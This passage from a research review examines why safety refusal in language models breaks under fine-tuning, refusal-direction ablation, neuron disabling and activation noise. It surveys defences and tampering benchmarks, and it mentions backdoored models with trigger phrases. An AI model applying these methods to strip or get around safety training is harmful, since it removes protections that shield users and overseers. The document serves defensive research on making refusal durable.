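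*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this claim for a fixed number of training steps, under assumptions about how the base model continues a text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the effect to all the standard training methods, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger corrections. However, the depth varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. Ordinary training on answer pairs scored 3.3 on average, and a staged version scored 9.0.

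### Why fine-tuning changes the same tokens first

For each token in an example answer, the training error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the push on the token's logit is 1 − p. If a chat model gives a complying opening a probability of 0.001, the error is 6.9 and the push is 0.999. If it gives a word in the middle of the answer a probability of 0.8, the error is 0.22 and the push is 0.2. Fine-tuning on harmful answers therefore pushes hardest on the opening tokens, where safety training had moved the model furthest from its base version.

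When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the error and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the fine-tuned model soon differed most from the original at those tokens. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

Harmless fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten steps of training on summaries raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Chat models have also learned stock openings for helpful answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Training examples of summaries or database queries usually start with the answer itself, an opening to which the model assigns a low probability, so the first steps are large. Qi and colleagues suggest that these steps accidentally disturb the openings of refusals.

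### Protecting the opening

If refusal depends on the opening, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues did this by multiplying each token's gradient by a weight,

w = 2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), with Δ = log p_original − log p_new

At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. As the new model makes the token more probable, Δ becomes negative and w shrinks, which slows further learning. When the token has become about 7.4 times as probable (Δ = −2), a strong constraint with β = 2 reduces w to 0.04, while a weak one with β = 0.1 leaves it at 0.90. The experiments used strong constraints on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest.

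They also began with small steps that gradually grew larger, so there were two changes to separate. The table shows Llama 2 7B's harmful compliance after fine-tuning on three kinds of example:

| Method | Harmful answers | Summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gradual start only | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Protected opening only | 29.1% | 23.1% | 2.0% |
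| Both | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

When the fine-tuning examples were harmful, most of the reduction in compliance came from protecting the opening of the answer. With a gradual start and the weak constraint on every token, compliance was still 86.2%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on harmful answers defeats refusal at the opening.

For summaries, a gradual start prevented nearly all the loss, while protecting only the opening prevented almost none. For the database task, either change was enough, so those results don't show which matters more. Accidental loss of refusal thus seems to depend at least as much on a few oversized early steps as on which tokens those steps change. The loss is also far from universal. Gemma 7B complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests after each of the three harmless tasks that Qi and colleagues tried, though they trained it with smaller steps than they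 used for Llama.

Training Llama to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer made its refusal deeper and harder to remove. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised harmful compliance to 55%, compared with 89% for the original model, so depth alone doesn't make refusal durable.

### Why harmless examples can hit refusal

A random change to the weights, like noise, should seldom disable a small mechanism. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, then reviews the experiments that contradict it. In these experiments, fine-tuning often weakens refusal, does so quickly, and does more damage with some tasks than with others. The weight changes must therefore be less random with respect to refusal than the argument requires.

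Fine-tuning on harmless examples may weaken refusal because some of their gradients conflict directly with those for safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by comparing the two sets of gradients. Examples with the least conflict did less damage than randomly chosen ones, but harmful compliance still exceeded 52% in every condition. Direct conflict therefore worsens the loss of refusal but isn't necessary for it.

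These two results are compatible if answering and refusing share parts of the network. Training on any answer then changes those parts, even if the example doesn't oppose refusal. Answering and refusing share the opening of the answer, and *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that they also share a set of attention heads, which carry both refusal and signals linked to hallucination. Fine-tuning suppresses these heads to improve performance on the task, which also weakens refusal. On either account, refusal is vulnerable because it overlaps with other behaviour, whereas the small-mechanism explanation emphasises how separate it is.

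### Abilities under a wrapper

After fine-tuning disrupts a model's refusals, the model can answer competently only if safety training left its earlier abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined whether fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities, using small networks whose abilities they controlled. They propose that if pretraining has taught a model to compute f(x), fine-tuning usually teaches it to compute g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation they call a wrapper, so the model still computes f.

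In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, with far more practice on *a* than on *b*. Fine-tuning then trained it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one, which would be a wrapper around the old ability. Three tests supported this explanation. After fine-tuning with small training steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's counting of *a*. A linear classifier could still read the count of *a* from the model's activations. The model also relearned the old task faster than a comparison model could learn it. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

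Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. In two versions, only 12% of stories had a twist after the first fine-tuning, the same share as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the shares were 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories. The training error, which is firmer evidence, fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never fell as low in the controls.

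In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers, to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic language. The average toxicity score of this early 24-layer model fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

Lee and colleagues had already identified MLP neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron i adds its own vector v_i to the residual stream:

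output of neuron i = σ(x·k_i) v_i

Here x is the activation entering the MLP, k_i determines what the neuron responds to, and σ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. DPO left k_i and v_i almost unchanged for the toxic neurons, but it slightly altered many neurons in earlier layers, which together shifted x by an offset δ. For example, if x·k_i was 1.5 and δ·k_i is −2, the neuron's input is now −0.5 and it hardly responds. The toxic vectors are still there, but the fine-tuned model triggers them less. Making just seven of these neurons respond more strongly returned toxicity to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

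Both studies found that the old ability survived, but what covered it took different forms. Jain and colleagues' wrappers were often confined to a few neurons, while the DPO offset was spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving far from the original model favours many small changes over a few large ones. A wrapper can therefore be fragile without being confined to a few neurons. GPT-2 medium does not refuse requests, so applying the result to refusal is an extrapolation.

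The wrapper account explains why a model that has stopped refusing can still answer well. But the wrapper and the ability are stored in the same kind of weights, so the account doesn't explain why further training should remove only the wrapper. *RefusalGuard* (2026) shows that harmful fine-tuning does damage the wrapper. As Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned, the projection of its activations onto the original cone of refusal directions shrank, and the cone itself moved. Recognition of harm may be more durable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' activations still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far into the text, most clearly when the experimenters inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Most of the Dolphin models also still seemed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

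### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a disturbed model moves back towards the distribution from which it saw the most data, a tendency they call elasticity. This would help explain why the model loses the behaviour it learned later.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits. Let D₁ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, D₂ a much smaller one such as the safety data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, after a correction that makes them comparable. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, the theorem is

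dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", and both derivatives are positive. As the new data grows, the model gets worse at both older datasets, but at the smaller one about k times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer one stretches more. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight chat model, k would be about 1,700 if D₂ were the example conversations used in fine-tuning.

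The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including a particular statistical form for the data. A more basic problem is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so their order makes no difference. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the latest data has an influence out of proportion to its size. If size alone decided the outcome, a few billion tokens could hardly have turned a text predictor into an assistant that refuses harmful requests. If the same argument held, models would also lose their helpful habits as easily as refusal, unless the new examples happened to reinforce them.

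Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The second direction, which moves the model back towards the base model, gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three kinds of data. On safety data the gap was often tiny, such as 0.2845 against 0.2883 in Llama 2 7B. The two directions also use different answers as training text, so the gap may arise simply because one set is easier to predict.

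The second test trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and levelled off at a lower level of safety than the others. Their higher starting point could explain the faster fall, but not the lower end point. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as elasticity predicts.

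Both of these results come from pushing a model in the unsafe direction, so we can't tell from them whether the model is returning to its base behavior or learning from the new examples. Llama 2 7B's results help distinguish the two. The base model gave harmful answers to about 69% of the 330 harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning raised the chat model's rate from almost zero to between 3% and 25%, depending on the data, which is at most about a third of the way back to the base model's rate. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised it to 89%. A return to base behavior alone would not push the rate so far above the base model's, so those examples must also have taught the model to comply.

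### Tampering with 21 models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current test of how tampering affects both refusal and competence. It covers nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds fine-tune a model on harmless text, six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and one changes its activations while it runs. The models come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and include base models, chat models and five variants of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

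For almost every combination, Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts with different training settings. They scored harmful answers with StrongREJECT and measured competence with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. They reported the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%.

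Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74 out of 1. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Llama 3 8B still refused about 10% of the time. Its answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 for both how specific and how convincing they were, though a convincing answer can still be wrong.

After malicious tampering, the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B both refused about 10% of the time, even though only the chat version had received safety training. In Qwen3, some effect of the later training seemed to remain. The 4-billion-parameter chat model had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version, partly because it refused more often (15% against 9%) and partly because its answers were less detailed.

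In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. With one kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. With a second kind, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 0.89. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, but mainly because their answers were worse. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B refused about as often as the 8-billion-weight base version.

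Four of the five defended variants refused about as rarely after malicious tampering as the undefended model. One of the four, trained with CRL, held up better against harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. But its worst score was 0.87, nearly the same as the undefended model's 0.88. The fifth variant, trained with TAR, still refused 38% of the time, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. However, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Guessing would score about 10%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but regrading raised the score only to 24%.

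Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none resisted the full range of tampering while preserving competence. A defence they had tuned for the purpose did better against a milder form of harmful fine-tuning, after which Qwen3 8B scored 0.07 instead of 0.56.

### How much competence survived by selection

The 10% limit excluded attempts that removed refusal but also ruined the model. Hossain and colleagues had good reason to impose it, since a compliant but incompetent model is little use to anyone planning harm. But because of this limit, the results show that fine-tuning can remove refusal and leave competence nearly intact, not that it usually does.

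Without the limit, the most compliant version of a model was sometimes badly damaged. One kind of harmful fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% also allowed higher StrongREJECT scores, especially in two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Across 48 combinations of model and tampering, changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT scores had a correlation of −0.39, so tampering that raised compliance more also tended to reduce competence somewhat more.

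The permitted fall in score is also not much larger than the test's sampling error. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the permitted fall is 4.5 points. Choosing the most compliant of up to 40 attempts will therefore sometimes admit one whose true loss exceeded the limit. For the TAR variant, the permitted fall was less than 2 points from a score that was already poor, so staying within the limit is almost no evidence of whether that model was still useful.

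## Whether refusal can be made as durable as competence

Hossain and colleagues found no defence that both resisted the full range of tampering and kept the model competent. Defences can still help test explanations of why refusal fails before competence does. If refusal depends on too small a mechanism, spreading it over more of the network should make it more durable. If safety training covers too few kinds of input, training on perturbed activations should help. If the problem is instead that competence survives, only a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge will be safe once refusal has failed.

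If a defence makes refusal more durable, that doesn't prove its designers were right about why refusal was fragile. Training meant to spread refusal more widely through a model also gives the model more practice in refusing, which may explain the improvement. A model that refuses nearly everything will also look robust in any test that counts only harmful answers. The results are therefore informative only if they are compared with those of the same training without the component being tested, and if the model still answers harmless requests.

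### Spreading refusal over several directions

A fail-closed lock stays shut when a part breaks, and a fail-open lock releases. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current chat models is fail-open, because removing one direction usually stops it. Their training method works in rounds:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
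2. Remove that direction from every activation while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse them anyway.
3. Search the retrained model for a new direction, remove both directions, and train again.
4. Continue for ten rounds, each time removing every direction found so far.

With k directions, the removal is

h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions. For a single direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. The training data contain 5,000 harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model wrote, and 4,700 harmless ones. On the harmless requests nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. The finished model runs normally, with all its directions in place.

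Coalson and Hong tested five chat models against six ways of rewording harmful requests to get past refusal. The table shows average harmful compliance, average accuracy on six ordinary tests, and the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered, before and after the training:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Ordinary tests | Borderline requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
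| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 58.5% → 57.9% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 61.0% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 61.2% → 60.3% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 67.5% → 67.1% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 68.4% → 68.0% | 94% → 96% |

The training lowered accuracy by less than one point in every model. It increased over-refusal more than the paper's headline figure suggests. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but this averages the borderline requests with plainly harmless ones, which the models almost always answered. On the borderline requests alone, the average share answered fell from 92% to 80%.

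The best evidence that refusal had spread comes from Llama 3 8B, where removing all ten directions from the trained model raised harmful compliance from zero to only 1%. In a comparison model, each training round removed only the newest direction, so the model could still use earlier ones. That model also learned several directions that could induce refusal, but removing all ten raised compliance to 97%, so having several directions was not enough to provide backup.

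The 1% figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the model was trained to refuse without those same ten directions. When Coalson and Hong searched the trained Llama for a new direction, removing the best one they found produced 17% compliance, compared with 93% in the original model. In the other three models they tested this way, compliance was at most 1.5%.

They also disabled safety-critical neurons, following the procedure of Wei and colleagues. Three of the four original models reached at least 85% compliance while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tests. After fail-closed training, the models lost about 19% of their accuracy before compliance passed that level. This makes refusal nearly as durable as competence, since damage severe enough to stop refusal now harms the model's other abilities too. However, they counted any answer that didn't open with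 a stock refusal as compliance, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Fail-closed training supports the small-mechanism explanation, since refusal becomes harder to break when the training removes a bottleneck. A few rounds of this training also gave refusal some backup, which shows that late training was not too late to create it. The redundancy explanation had left that possibility open.

### Removing the neurons instead

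Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply a similar idea to neurons. They find safety neurons by comparing a model's activity on pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one harmless. Then they fine-tune the model on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, plus 1,000 harmless examples, while gradually disabling those neurons, starting with the most important. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. The researchers then switch the neurons back on, so the finished model has both the original mechanism and whatever it learned to use while they were off.

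After training, four models were searched again for safety neurons, which were then disabled in five steps. The highest StrongREJECT score for each request, averaged over all requests, was 0.71–0.81 in the original models and 0.11–0.33 in the trained ones. Removing the refusal direction also had much less effect, although the training had not targeted it. In Gemma 2 2B, the score after removal was 0.80 for the original model and 0.08 for the trained one. For ten kinds of reworded request, average harmful compliance dropped from 42–69% to 13–33%.

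Gemma 2 2B also provides the comparison needed to separate the special ingredient from the extra practice:

| Training of Gemma 2 2B | Score after disabling safety neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Same examples, nothing disabled | 0.52 |
| Same examples, random neurons disabled | 0.50 |
| Same examples, all safety neurons disabled at once | 0.38 |
| Same examples, safety neurons disabled gradually | 0.23 |

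Extra practice in refusing accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and disabling the safety neurons accounts for the rest. The random control shows that the training has to disable the parts that refusal depends on, not just disturb the network, which is what the small-mechanism explanation predicts.

After training, the four models refused 1% to 4% of borderline harmless requests, compared with 2% to 5% before. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14. Arditi and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall when they removed refusal, so both results fit the idea that this test partly measures something close to refusal.

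In a harder test, the experimenters disabled neurons in 15 steps instead of five, and the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. A StrongREJECT score can also stay low because the answers are vague or broken, so this result would be stronger with a competence score for the same damaged models. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from the scope of their defence.

### Spreading refusal along the answer

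Safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, so refusal can be concentrated in the first few words as well as in a few directions in the model's internal states. Longer refusals that explain the problem with a request before declining it should spread the decision over more of the answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, disabling the neurons behind stock refusals left explanatory warnings in place, which gives some reason to expect this approach to work.

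In a related method, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer. Coalson and Hong retested this training on Llama 3 8B. With the refusal direction removed, it reduced harmful compliance from 92% to 2%, or to 16% when the direction was found by optimisation. The simpler training did about as well as their own fail-closed method (0% and 17%) without ever removing a direction, which complicates their case.

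But the simpler training made that Llama model much less useful. It answered only 26% of the borderline harmless requests, compared with 92% after fail-closed training, and its conversation rating fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Much of its apparent robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the same training didn't affect how often the model answered borderline requests, but it barely improved safety. The model still complied with 40% of harmful requests on average.

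After the training, one kind of rewording still got harmful answers from that Gemma model 82% of the time, the same rate as before. The rewording reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity, harmful compliance fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Training the model to return to a refusal had therefore not given it a second mechanism for refusing.

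Neither kind of spreading guarantees the other, and refusal that is redundant across directions can still depend on how the answer begins. Fail-closed training gave Llama 3 8B many ways to refuse, but the model still continued with harmful content at least 83% of the time when its answer already began with complying words. Averaged over all five models, the training reduced such continuations from 50% to 22%.

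### Training against the worst perturbation

The coverage explanation suggests training a model to refuse when its activations are unfamiliar. Latent adversarial training does this with perturbations chosen to do the most damage. Let f be the part of the network before the perturbed layer, g the part after it, x a harmful request and y a refusal. The training problem is

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε

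where θ is the model's weights, L is the error and δ is a vector no longer than ε, added to the activations. The inner problem finds the vector that makes the refusal least probable. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that vector. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two, taking a few gradient steps to find δ and then one to improve the weights.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. Instead of making the refusal less probable, their inner problem makes a particular harmful answer ỹ as probable as possible:

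min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with |δ| ≤ ε

A simple calculation shows why this might protect against noise as well. Suppose the margin in favour of refusing is w·h and w has length 5. Adding the worst vector of length 1, which points directly against w, lowers the margin by 5. Adding a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries typically changes it by only 5/64, or about 0.08. A model that withstands the worst vector should then withstand much longer random ones. Real layers are not linear, so this still needs to be tested.

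Across six kinds of test, the original Llama 3 8B complied with an average of 19.6% of harmful requests. This fell to 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after refusal training with perturbations. The training with perturbations also perturbed the token embeddings, so the 1.8% isn't the effect of latent adversarial training alone. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while ordinary refusal training left the score unchanged.

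A second experiment tests the coverage explanation more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the models answer harmfully, and trained them to be harmless on data that did not contain the trigger. In one model, an automated harmlessness score for answers to triggered requests averaged −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and +2.7 after training with perturbed activations. Perturbing the activations prepared the model for an input that the harmlessness training never contained, as the coverage explanation predicts.

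Independent tests partly confirmed this. When Coalson and Hong applied latent adversarial training to their five models, harmful compliance averaged 2.1%, statistically hard to distinguish from the 1.6% of their own method. But the models answered only 61% of the borderline harmless requests, down from 92%, and Llama 2 7B answered 10%. Removing the refusal direction still produced harmful compliance of 52% in Llama 3 8B and 57% in Gemma 2 2B, though at most 7% in the other two models tested. Training against vectors of limited length had left two of the four models dependent on one direction for refusal.

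### Simulating the loss of the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search for the worst vector with a shortcut. They found that successful rewordings of harmful requests shift activations against the refusal direction, and that restoring the component along it made most of those rewordings fail. Their method, ReFAT, therefore removes the refusal direction during training, as a cheap stand-in for the worst perturbation. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the error is on average

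−p log P(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(y | x)

where p is how often the training removes the direction. The model also trains on harmless requests with nothing removed. Because the direction changes as the weights do, Yu and colleagues recalculate it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

The table shows harmful compliance when the experimenters removed the refusal direction from the finished models. The ordinary refusal training used the same examples, so it isolates the effect of the removal during training:

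| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point, and the share of borderline harmless requests that the models answered fell by at most four points. With the direction removed, the trained Llama sometimes began in the friendly tone of an answer that complies and then declined, so its refusal no longer depended entirely on how the answer began.

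This success doesn't clearly favour one explanation. ReFAT trains on perturbed activations, which should help if the coverage explanation is right, but it also forces the model to learn another way to refuse, which makes the refusal mechanism less concentrated. Its failures fit the coverage explanation better. Some reworded requests still got past refusal when they pushed the model into another language or into informal English, both unlike the standard English requests that Yu and colleagues used to calculate the refusal direction.

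Independent support is weak. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results, so they tested DeepRefusal, a related method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. When they removed a refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests without DeepRefusal and between 16% and 38% with it. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that DeepRefusal also raised the share of borderline harmless requests that their Llama model wrongly refused, from 5% to 48%.

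### A weakest layer that moves

Most of these defences faced deliberate attempts to defeat refusal, but Gu and colleagues trained models against random noise in the activations. They collected cases in which noise at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into a harmful one. Then they fine-tuned the model for 20 steps to give its original safe answer with similar noise added at that layer. They blended the new weights with the original ones, giving the new weights as large a share as possible without lowering accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by more than five points.

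These are the results for three chat models, before and after:

| Model | New weights in blend | Harmful compliance at worst layer | Worst layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 60% → 28% | 9 → 7 | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 36% → 13% | 14 → 19 | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 35% → 30% | 17 → 14 | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

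Training on perturbed activations therefore helped models resist noise, but it could also reduce their accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B could take only a tenth of the new weights before its accuracy fell too far, and it gained the least protection. Its CommonsenseQA score did not change, but because the blend contained so little of the new weights, this is weak evidence of how full protection would affect accuracy.

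After training at particular layers, the layer most vulnerable to noise changed in every model, which Gu and colleagues compare to a game of whack-a-mole. The change suggests that vulnerability is spread through the network rather than confined to one defective layer. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, since the new worst layer was less vulnerable than the old one. The training also reduced harmful answers when noise was added at other layers.

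Some of the movement may also be chance. After training, the layers differed less in vulnerability, so small random differences could decide which was most vulnerable. On another set of requests, the untrained Qwen model was already most vulnerable at layer 19, the layer its weak point supposedly moved to after training.

The results fit a narrow form of the coverage explanation, in which a model resists the kind of disturbance it trained on. So does Shahani and colleagues' finding that deeper safety training gave no extra protection against noise. However, Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same examples without noise and reported only the time and memory this took, not whether it protected the models. Some of the protection may therefore come from extra practice in giving safe answers.

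### Disrupting harmful answers from within

Other defences accept that refusal may fail and try to make the model incompetent at whatever comes next. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations become useless once it starts to produce harmful text. The training error compares the new model's activation with the original model's activation on the same text:

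error = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b × |h_new − h_old| on ordinary text

The first term pushes the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones. For example, if the original activation were (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would have a cosine similarity of zero with it and incur no penalty. The second term keeps activations for ordinary text where they were. During training, a gradually falls and b rises, which shifts weight from the first term to the second.

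With circuit breakers, average harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B, while average scores on standard tests fell by no more than half a point. When an answer already began with complying words, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 85% to 3%. Fail-closed training did little for the same model in a similar test, which suggests that circuit breakers act throughout an answer, while the decision to refuse mostly comes at the start. These figures show that the models became less able to give harmful answers, but they don't show that the models still refused, because a model with circuit breakers may produce nonsense instead.

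Circuit breakers did less well in later tests. Schwinn (2024) reports in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that their protection failed completely under a stronger version of one of the original tests. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko disabled safety neurons found by one method, Llama 3 8B scored 0.79 on StrongREJECT with circuit breakers and 0.84 without them. When they disabled neurons found by another method, the scores were 0.16 and 0.81. The model evidently still had the knowledge to answer, and its protection again depended on a small part of the network.

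Methods for making a model unlearn a subject have a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security in a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained it repeatedly on two examples from the suppressed material. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost test performance, or 60% if the suppression had included latent adversarial training. Two examples cannot teach a whole subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

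### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't reveal information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned harmless ones to part of the training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

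The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about that subject. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best methods applied after pretraining. By comparison, ten steps of harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in Qi and colleagues' Llama.

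The amount of data helps explain the difference. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens during pretraining. The 300 million tokens of later training would replace less than 1% of that. Restoring missing knowledge takes much more data than undoing a refusal, which only requires changing how the model uses what it already knows. This supports the view that failed refusals are dangerous because the model's competence survives. It doesn't show that models store their knowledge redundantly, because knowledge a model never learned would be hard to restore even if models stored each fact in only one place.

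The developers ran these tests themselves, but they have released the models for others to examine. The models were fairly weak and had not been trained as chat assistants, so the experiment shows that ignorance can last but does not show that refusal can last. The filters tended to remove too much, which could make the models less useful to a biologist with a legitimate question even if unrelated abilities were unharmed.

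Filtering also fails when the dangerous information it removed appears in the model's input, for example from a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. Circuit breakers offered some additional protection in this case, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

Many harmful requests need no specialised knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove the second ability without damaging the first. Fraud was also one of the categories where both random vectors and harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal most. For such requests, a model still has to recognise the harm and decline.
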